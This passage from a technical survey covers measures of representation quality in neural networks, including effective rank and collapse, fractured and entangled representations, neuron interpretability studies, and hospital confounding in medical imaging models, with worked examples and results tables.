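| ViT (55) | 5 (0.41 to 0.65) | 4 (0.44 to 0.61) | 0 | 5 (−0.38 to −0.91) |
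| Supervised (209) | 5 (0.24 to 0.52) | 2 (0.29 to 0.36) | 0 | 3 (−0.56 to −0.66) |
| Self-supervised (32) | 2 (0.41 to 0.62) | 6 (0.37 to 0.89) | 5 (−0.63 to −0.91) | 5 (−0.46 to −0.88) |

Within a single architecture, effective rank was more consistent than intrinsic dimension. It had a significant correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, compared with 16 for intrinsic dimension. Width may explain part of this, because representations with more coordinates can have a higher effective rank. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of coordinates, many of the correlations disappeared or changed sign. For RegNet on CIFAR-100, the correlation went from 0.90 to −0.54.

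Effective rank did worst on the self-supervised models, for which Garrido and colleagues had proposed it. But this comparison mixed different training methods and used the encoder's output instead of the projector's, so it did not test the use they recommended. Self-clustering was informative for self-supervised models but not for supervised ones. Many supervised vision transformers scored close to 1 whether or not they were accurate, possibly because their representations shared a large common component.

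### Effective rank in recent self-supervised training

Several papers from 2026 report effective rank alongside accuracy to show that a training method prevents collapse. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) describes a method for medical images so large that a computer can process only a few at a time. Such small batches make it harder for standard methods to keep the representations apart, so IConE stores a learned target vector for every training image and pushes these vectors apart.

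With batches of four images, IConE averaged 63.6% accuracy on a k-NN test (k = 1) over six datasets of three-dimensional scans, compared with 55.8% for the best of seven other methods. With batches of 64, the figures were 62.5% and 59.1%. IConE also had a high effective rank at every batch size, and effective rank and accuracy were strongly correlated across the methods.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk report effective rank and RankMe as separate measures, but the only real difference in their definitions is that effective rank first subtracts each column's average. They had already standardised every column to an average of zero and a variance of one, so the two measures should give the same number. Standardising can also hide a shrunken direction. The representation (x₁, 0.1x₂) from the previous section has an effective rank of 1.36, but standardising its columns raises this to 2.

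Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, examined models that learn simulated control tasks by predicting representations of future states. A standard anti-collapse penalty acts on the projector's output. The projector subtracts the average of each batch, so the penalty cannot correct a large component that all the encoder's outputs share. SADL adds a penalty on the encoder itself. These are the results for a model called LeWM after one pass through the training data, together with its untrained state:

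| Encoder | Effective rank | Share of signal that varies between inputs | Average cosine between inputs | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.2 | 0.01% | 0.999 | 21.5% |
| No anti-collapse penalty | 69.4 | below 0.0001% | 1.000 | 24.1% |
| Penalty on projector only | 14.5 | 3.3% | 0.967 | 31.9% |
| Penalties on projector and encoder (SADL) | 52.7 | 98.6% | 0.012 | 65.0% |

With the standard penalty, adding SADL more than tripled effective rank and doubled task success. A second model, INTACT, improved from 14.8 to 52.5 in effective rank and from 45.8% to 95.4% in task success. But an encoder that had collapsed completely had the highest effective rank in the table. Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. When representations are almost identical, the remaining differences are numerical noise, which can be spread over many directions and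 produce a high effective rank. The share of the signal that varies between inputs reveals the collapse, so it is worth reporting alongside effective rank.

SADL's accuracy gains on image classification were much smaller. Average accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.0% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and from 78.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10, which was within the variation between runs.

De Melo Costa and colleagues compare rank and accuracy on images more clearly. They briefly trained a self-supervised model on ImageNet with two ways of preventing collapse. SIGReg adds a penalty that spreads out the representations, and ResidualPred changes the prediction network so that it starts close to copying its input.

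| Training method | Linear accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With ResidualPred | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

Accuracy and effective rank increase together, but not in proportion. SIGReg and ResidualPred have nearly the same effective rank, but their accuracies differ by 2.5 percentage points. De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude, as Garrido and colleagues had, that high effective rank is necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy on images.

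### Why label-free measures cannot see confounding

All the measures in this section depend only on the positions of the points, not on what a direction stands for, such as a disease or the scanner that took the image. Suppose a dataset has four scans, one for each combination of disease (1 or −1) and scanner (1 or −1). One encoder represents each scan as (3 × disease, scanner) and another as (3 × scanner, disease). Both produce the same four points, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), but the second swaps the points of the two scans whose disease and scanner values differ.

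| Representation | Effective rank | Stable rank | Condition number | Self-clustering | Linear accuracy on disease | 1-NN accuracy on disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3 × disease, scanner) | 1.75 | 1.11 | 3 | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |
| (3 × scanner, disease) | 1.75 | 1.11 | 3 | 0.52 | 100% | 0% |

In the second representation, each scan's nearest neighbour comes from the same scanner and has the opposite diagnosis. No label-free measure, including intrinsic dimension, can distinguish this representation from the first, because the distances between the points are the same in both. An encoder could also encode an irrelevant property, such as the patient's age group, instead of disease and have the same spectrum. This is a practical problem in pathology, where *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre a tissue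 image came from affects how encoders represent it.

Adding a confounder can also raise the effective rank. If a representation has one direction for disease and gains a second, equally strong direction for the scanner, its effective rank rises from 1 to 2. This ambiguity may be why researchers interpret a high effective rank in opposite ways. *Dense Feature Learning* treats it as a sign of a rich representation, whereas *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a study of language models, treats it as a sign of noise.

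*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) shows that the same increase in effective rank can help one task and harm another. In its example, rescaling two directions changes their variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8 without changing the information in the representation. This raises effective rank, calculated from the variances, from 1.38 to 1.96. A linear model with a fixed penalty on large weights then predicts a target that lies along one of these directions. Its error in this setup is 1/(1 + λ)², where λ is the variance of that direction. The error rises from 0.128 to 0.207 for a target along the first direction and falls from 0.694 to 0.309 for one along the second.

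A more elaborate measure, *LiDAR* (2023), is designed to count only useful directions. It compares the variation between images with the variation between altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and then computes an effective rank. This reduces the influence of changes caused by cropping. But all the crops of a scan come from the same scanner, so a direction that identifies the scanner would still count as useful. Detecting such a direction requires some information about the scanner or the disease, such as the diagnoses used to compute the two accuracy columns in the table.

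## Fractured and entangled representations, and whether they matter

A network may encode one regularity several times in disconnected pieces, or mix properties that vary independently, and neither fault shows up in the spectrum of its representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to cause both faults together, even in a network whose output is perfect, and calls the result a fractured entangled representation.

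If a model counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, its representation of counting would be fractured. If the type of object also affected the total, the representation would be entangled as well. In what Kumar and colleagues call a unified factored representation, a single mechanism counts everything, unaffected by the type of object.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" argues against the rarely stated assumption that good representations develop by themselves as models get more data and computing power. Braun and colleagues had already shown that low error on new data does not determine the representation in linear networks, so better performance in these networks need not mean better representations.

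### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiment uses small networks that take a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and return its hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture. Each hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so its activations form a picture too, and a researcher can see how the network builds up its output. A language model has far too many possible inputs to visualise its neurons this way.

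One of the networks, which generates a picture of a skull, evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the software randomly altered the networks that generated those pictures to produce the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. There was no target picture, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published.

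Gradient descent had failed on the irregular skull network in all three attempts, so Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull image, and the resulting image looks the same as the original.

The task is regression on a single 256 × 256 image. The network trained on all 65,536 pixels in each of its 100,000 updates. The task has no classes and no separate test set, so there is no accuracy to report.

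| | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it |
| Hidden neurons | 24 distinct patterns, with separate neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth | Many more patterns, often with irregular fine detail |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often a recognisable change, such as a wider mouth or a wink | A distorted picture, almost always with broken symmetry |

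The last row comes from weight sweeps, which vary one weight over a range of values, keep the others fixed, and redraw the picture each time. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained apple network, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. Networks with only ReLU neurons, the more usual design, were disorganised in the same way.

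The published figures show only some of the sweeps. Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still broadly representative, and they posted the complete set online so readers can check the choice. The comparison still relies on visual judgement. They do not report what share of sweeps preserved the symmetry, or give any numerical score for fracture or entanglement.

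A score for symmetry alone would be easy to define. If a(x, y) is a neuron's activation, its symmetric part is

s(x, y) = [a(x, y) + a(−x, y)] / 2,

and the score is the variance of s divided by the variance of a. It is 1 for a perfectly symmetric pattern and about 0.5 if the two sides are unrelated. But this works only because we know in advance which regularity to look for. For a language model, someone would first have to list the regularities that it ought to represent once.

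### What the comparison can establish

The evolved network shows that a well-organised solution exists within the architecture, but gradient descent did not find it in this case. It is harder to say why, because the networks differed in how they grew, whether they had a fixed target, and whether people guided the process.

Human choice may also have favoured the property that the sweeps test. Visitors chose among randomly altered copies of a network, so a network whose alterations produced orderly variations was more likely to have attractive descendants. Gradient descent reduced only the error in the picture, and that objective did not reward orderly effects from single weights.

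Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution, but with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets instead of human guidance. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters as well as the training algorithm, although a larger network is only indirect evidence of fracture.

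### The objection about the wrong basis

A layer's activations define a space, and the individual neurons are only one choice of axes, or basis, for it. The trained skull network may be well organised along other axes.

A much smaller network shows how this could happen. Suppose the task is to compute |x|, the absolute value of x. A unified network has one neuron that computes |x|. A fractured network has two neurons. The right-hand neuron computes x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the left-hand neuron computes -x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. All output weights in both networks are 1. The table shows what happens if we raise one output weight in each network to 1.5, using the right-hand neuron's weight in the fractured network.

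| Network | Output at −1 and 1 | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unified | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Fractured | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 |

The fractured network's two neurons add up to |x|, and their difference is x. Along these new axes, the layer does contain a single symmetric feature, |x|. Pictures of individual neurons can therefore make a layer look more disorganised than it is.

Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer of the trained network along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but still much less organised than the evolved network's. The researchers also changed groups of weights together in random directions, which does not favour any particular axes. The evolved network's skull image kept its symmetry, while the trained network's became distorted.

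The random changes show that most directions in the trained network are disruptive, whatever axes we use to describe them, but a good basis could still exist. In the small example, a random change would usually alter the weights on both x and |x|, breaking the symmetry even though a symmetric axis exists.

That may matter more for further learning than whether a good basis exists. Suppose new examples, all from the right side, show that the output at 1 should be 1.5. The unified network raises its only weight, which also corrects the left side. The fractured network raises only the weight of its right-hand neuron, because the other neuron is zero on all the new examples, so its output at −1 is still 1. Describing the fractured layer by |x| and x still leaves the left side uncorrected, because gradient descent then changes the two weights equally, from 1 and 0 to 1.25 and 0.25, and the output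 at −1 is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.

Fracture can also be useful. If only the right side should change, as in a wink, the fractured network can learn this exactly, while the unified network's single weight can only fit a compromise between the two sides. Fracture is a disadvantage when the new task follows the old regularity.

### From one picture to large models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a model of everything a large network does, with each pixel standing for one possible input. The comparison is loose. The skull network was trained on every input 100,000 times and had only one picture to learn, so it had little need to reuse anything. A language model must handle far more inputs than it is trained on, which may favour shared mechanisms.

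They accept that more data could lead to more unified representations. A network that had to draw many different skulls might eventually learn a single representation of their common symmetry, but they leave that experiment to future work. Their main reply is that data will always be sparse at the frontiers of knowledge, where new ideas depend most on applying general principles to unfamiliar cases.

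Kumar and colleagues' best-known example from a language model comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. They call this clear evidence that the model used different mechanisms for different objects. But a single adding mechanism could also have failed because it received poor information about the animals, and they did not examine the model's internal activations. The later GPT-4 answered both questions correctly.

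The improvement does not settle the question either, because GPT-4 may have unified its methods of adding or may have had enough separate methods to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues consider both possibilities. Behaviour alone cannot test the hypothesis if failures count as evidence of fracture but successes do not count against it.

Evidence from inside a model is more useful than errors in its output. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked the state of the board, but partly through narrow rules that applied only when particular squares were occupied. They also cite work showing that language models do arithmetic with collections of rules for limited ranges of numbers. These findings resemble fracture more closely than a wrong answer to a sum does, although several partial rules can also work together as one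 method.

Whether learning order matters is easier to test in a classifier. New heads on Mutlu's digit networks were almost equally accurate regardless of which digits the networks had learned first. Mutlu did not measure fracture, but the result is a reason not to assume that a different order does much practical harm.

### What studies of individual neurons measure

Recent studies of neurons in language models have reached more optimistic conclusions. They mainly address the older worry that neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. That worry led many researchers to study features extracted by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, instead of the neurons themselves.

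In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

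Many apparently unrelated neuron responses turned out to have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image network, with modern improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were.

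These results concern one kind of entanglement, the mixing of unrelated concepts in a neuron, but not fracture. In the fractured network that computes |x|, each neuron does exactly one thing, but the network still represents one regularity in two places. Separate neurons for counting bricks and counting apples would also pass Cammarata's test. Cammarata found that when a network has more capacity, many neurons for specific types of car replace a single car neuron. Counting the concepts each neuron represents can't show whether the new neurons add useful detail or store what all cars have in common several times.

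In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, helping to produce "John" both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the writer of John's Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

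This is also evidence against one kind of entanglement, but Kumar and colleagues use the word more broadly. Changing the "John" neuron could affect answers about both the tool and the Gospel, even though the neuron never adds two concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which comes closer to fracture. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe facts as distributed but readable. A fact is fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense if several neurons carry the same information independently, but not if each contributes a different part of the answer. The number of neurons is not enough to tell which is the case.

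Other studies measure sparsity, or how few neurons a model needs at one time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token, or piece of text, to a few specialised groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

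inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Neither the share nor the number is evidence about fracture or entanglement, because a small set of neurons can still contain duplicates or mix concepts.

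The wider dispute arises partly because researchers use different definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five ways researchers decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Results also vary between networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components were a better basis for explanations than neurons. This does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's view that much of the disorder in older networks comes from their architecture.

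### If the behaviour is right

Although both networks draw the same skull, Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference in their representations matters. In their view, fracture and entanglement harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning, which means learning new things without starting again.

Networks that compute the same function generalise equally well, as the four-item example showed. The claim about generalisation must therefore be that training which produces fractured representations also tends to find functions that do worse on new inputs. The skull experiment cannot test this, because its training data covered the whole picture.

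Continual learning is different, because networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same new examples, as the two networks for |x| did. The weight sweeps suggest that the trained skull network would be harder to adapt. But a sweep changes one weight at a time, or moves a group of weights in a random direction, while gradient descent can coordinate changes to many weights. Kumar and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train both skull networks on a second picture and compare how many examples each needed.

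Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test adaptation more directly with an inductive bias probe. They adapt a trained model to small new datasets generated from a proposed structure, then check whether its answers to new questions follow that structure. Models trained to predict the paths of orbiting bodies did so accurately, but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to related physics tasks. They behaved as if they had learned rules specific to each task. Their accuracy on the original task had not revealed this weakness. Because the probe measures only behaviour, it does not show whether fractured internal representations caused the weakness.

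### Generalising to new combinations

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies a task in which several hidden variables jointly determine a stream of yes-or-no observations. The network has to infer the value of one hidden variable, called the goal variable. An ideal observer tracks every combination of the variables' values, while a naive observer treats each variable separately and ignores how they interact.

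Factorization regret measures the difference between their beliefs about the goal variable. If p is the ideal observer's probability for each value and q is the naive observer's, it equals

Σ p log(p/q).

Suppose the goal variable has two possible values. If the ideal observer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the naive observer gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the regret is about 0.23. The regret is zero if their beliefs match.

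A fully trained recurrent network matched the ideal observer. A network with fixed random connections, in which only the final readout was trained, did no better than the naive observer. When only one variable was relevant, regret was zero and the gap between the networks disappeared. With two interacting variables, the naive observer and the random network sometimes became more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated.

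Schwarcz then reserved a tenth of the variables to test the model on new combinations. Training episodes included at most one reserved variable, never as the goal, while test episodes used only reserved variables. A model that learned a set of vectors describing how each variable interacts with others could handle the new combinations if the task had enough variables in total.

This supports the idea that reusable internal structure helps generalisation. But factorization regret measures how much the interactions between variables matter for a task. It is the same whichever network is used, so despite its name it does not measure how fractured a network is. The networks with trained and random connections also differed in ordinary accuracy, so comparing them does not show what structure adds when accuracy is equal. The results do show that treating variables separately helps only when they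 are independent.

### Editing what a model knows

Editing is the most practical reason to care about internal structure. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that training for predictive accuracy alone produces representations in which nobody can change one mechanism without changing others. The argument relies on the same kind of freedom as the matrix Q, since one part of a model can compensate for changes in another. Thomas proposes ways to detect edits whose effects spread too far, but leaves experiments to later work.

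Le and colleagues found that their skin-lesion classifier was hard to edit because its shortcut and core feature shared some connections, and removing one damaged the other.

Attempts to remove knowledge from language models face a related problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on questions about that information was poor evidence that it was gone. The finding does not depend on fracture, but it shows that internal structure can matter even when a model's measured behaviour is what its developers wanted.

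### Number and proportion in image networks

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, measured entanglement directly and then altered it. They showed image networks pictures of black and white dots and studied how the networks' representations encoded the total number of dots and the proportion that were white.

A linear classifier trained to tell which of two pictures had more dots scored 84.5% using activations from an untrained AlexNet and 85.4% using activations from one trained on ImageNet. When the classifier instead had to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, and that picture contained fewer white dots, it scored 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

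This difference was only partly visible in individual neurons. The share of neurons selective for number fell from 7.7% before training to 5.7% after, although the trained network's neurons were more sharply tuned. The researchers therefore looked at the whole representation. For number and for proportion, they found the one or two directions along which the representation varied most as that quantity changed. They then measured the angle between the two sets of directions, and the overlap between the network's responses to different combinations of number and proportion. Training on ImageNet increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all 12 architectures they tested.

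Trained and untrained networks differ in many other ways, so Cho and colleagues also edited the activations of trained networks without changing the weights. After each edit, they fitted new linear classifiers for both quantities. They then removed the directions for one quantity and measured how much worse the classifier for the other became.

| Edit | Accuracy of new classifiers | Damage from removing the other quantity |
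|---|---|---|
| Larger angle | Almost unchanged | Smaller |
| Smaller angle | Almost unchanged | Larger |
| More overlap | Lower | Larger |

More overlap reduced accuracy, so an ordinary test could detect it. Changing the angle by up to 15 degrees made little difference to accuracy, but it changed how far each quantity could be removed without harming the other. The experiment provides evidence about entanglement but not fracture, because it did not test whether the network represented either quantity more than once.

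## Medical images: representations organised by hospital

Hospitals use different scanners, chemicals and image formats, and they treat different patients. A medical image therefore contains clues to the hospital it came from. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, those clues also predict the diagnosis.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from both sites combined, its AUC (the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one) was 0.931. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. It was also lower when measured within each original site, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

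Pneumonia was much more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2% positive) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92% of the positive X-rays in the combined test set, but only about 20% of the negative ones. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861.

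The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient, which appear in a corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. To find out how much the hospital influenced the diagnosis, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

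| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the original hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

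In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. The AUC was 0.63 for whether a patient avoided refried beans and 0.73 for whether a patient avoided beer. The researchers traced these results to confounders in the data. The absurd labels made the shortcut obvious, but an AUC of 0.73 for a plausible disease could easily have been mistaken for a weak but real medical signal.

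### The robustness index

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue, and scanners turn the slices into digital images called slides. A pathology foundation model is an encoder trained on many slides, usually without diagnostic labels. Other developers can add their own heads to it. If the encoder's representation is organised by hospital, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten public models of this kind in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They used 2,000 small images, or patches, from five medical centres and five cancer types, one each in the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach. A classifier could therefore name the cancer by recognising the organ. The data covered 20 of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer type, with ten slides per combination and ten patches per slide.

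For every patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in the representation. Their robustness index adds up two counts over all patches and divides one by the other:

R = (neighbours of the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. An index above 1 means that cancer type influences which patches are close together more than centre does.

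A representation that ignored the centre would still have some same-centre neighbours by chance, so its index would be finite, although De Jong and colleagues describe an ideal index as infinite. In this dataset, a representation organised only by cancer type would score about 4, and one organised only by centre about 0.25. Random points would score about 1, because two random patches have the same 21% chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a centre. An index near 1 can therefore mean either that the two influences are balanced or that the representation contains neither, so it needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

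The next table shows five of the models. The accuracies come from linear classifiers on the frozen representations. (Those for Virchow2 use a version of its representation with 1,280 numbers.)

| Model | Accuracy on cancer type | Accuracy on centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
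| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.2 |

Phikon-v2 has the highest accuracy on cancer type in the table but the lowest index. Only Virchow2, of the ten models, has an index above 1. A linear classifier could still identify the centre from Virchow2's representation 95.7% of the time, because such classifiers can use a direction that has little effect on distances.

Models that identified the centre more accurately also tended to identify the cancer type more accurately. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the models may be using the centre to predict the cancer. But the centre alone cannot have contributed much, because guessing the cancer type from it would be right 25% of the time, no better than always answering "breast". Recognising individual slides could also explain this pattern, since it would help with both tasks. The paper does not mention keeping patches from the same slide together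 when dividing the data for training and testing.

### What the errors had in common

The errors are more direct evidence that the centre affected predictions. A k-NN classifier mislabels a patch when too many of its neighbours belong to the wrong class, so the researchers could identify the neighbours responsible for each error. They called such a neighbour a same-centre confounder if it came from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For example, a breast patch might be labelled "colon" because colon patches from the same centre surround it.

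This test covered only breast and colon, the two classes with data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the responsible neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and it was above 95% for the closest responsible neighbours in Phikon-v2.

De Jong and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier avoids these errors, which it could do by ignoring the directions that encode the centre. They counted the centre-related k-NN errors for each patch. Logistic regression, a linear method, was also more likely to misclassify patches with more of these errors. This suggests that the linear classifier was affected too, although some patches may be hard for any classifier.

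### PathoROB and a score for every sample

A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of the original ratio, which pulls the index towards 1 without showing which influence is stronger. PathoROB, a later benchmark from Kömen and colleagues, leaves these neighbours out. As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain, its version of the index uses only two kinds of neighbour:

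index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS is the number with another class but the same centre. The calculation also excludes patches from the same slide. This index runs from 0 to 1, and class and centre have equal influence at 0.5, rather than at 1 as in the original index.

The original index and the PathoROB index cannot be converted into each other. In the earlier example, 30 of 50 neighbours share the class and 40 share the centre, so the original index is 0.75. The PathoROB index also depends on how many neighbours share both. If 25 do, SO is 5, OS is 15 and the PathoROB index is 0.25. If 30 do, SO is 0 and the PathoROB index is 0.

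Grisi and colleagues compared 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset of lymph node patches with and without tumours. The accuracies below are from k-NN classifiers. The last three columns show how much of the data the index used and the results of a replacement score.

| Model | Accuracy on tumour | Accuracy on centre | PathoROB index | Samples used by the index | Median CRoMa | Samples with CRoMa at or below 0 |
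|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L were equally accurate on tumours, but their robustness indices were 0.662 and 0.013. Specialised training did not guarantee robustness either. DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, had an index of 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was less accurate on tumours than any of them.

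The index pools the counts from all samples, so a model can score well even if some samples are surrounded by patches of a different class from the same centre. It also drops any sample that has no SO or OS neighbours among its k nearest. PathoROB chooses the k that works best for classifying tissue with k-NN, which was 11 on Camelyon. But the first SO or OS neighbour typically appeared at around rank 149, so fewer than half of the samples counted for every model, and different models were scored on different samples. On the two other datasets that Grisi and colleagues used, k was 61 or 71, and the index dropped far fewer samples.

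The index also ignores how far away each neighbour is. Grisi and colleagues tried weighting the neighbours by distance, but no model's score on Camelyon changed by more than 0.07. They concluded that the fixed number of neighbours and the pooling were bigger problems.

Their replacement, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every sample a score. For each one, it finds the five nearest SO samples and the five nearest OS samples, however far away they are, and averages the distances in each group:

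CRoMa = (OS distance − SO distance) / (OS distance + SO distance).

If the average distances are 0.2 for OS and 0.3 for SO, the score is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2, so the sample is closer on average to patches that share only its centre than to patches that share only its class. A score of 0.2 means the OS patches are on average 1.5 times as far away as the SO patches.

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median sample score, but CONCH has nearly twice as many samples scoring at or below zero. The worst-scoring tenth of samples has a negative average score for every model on all three datasets.

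CRoMa adds less when the aim is only to rank models. On Camelyon, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the PathoROB index, and the two had correlations of −0.94 and −0.95 with k-NN accuracy in predicting the centre. Grisi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on data in which the centre increasingly predicted the label. Models with higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The PathoROB index had similar correlations at familiar centres, from 0.86 to 0.92.

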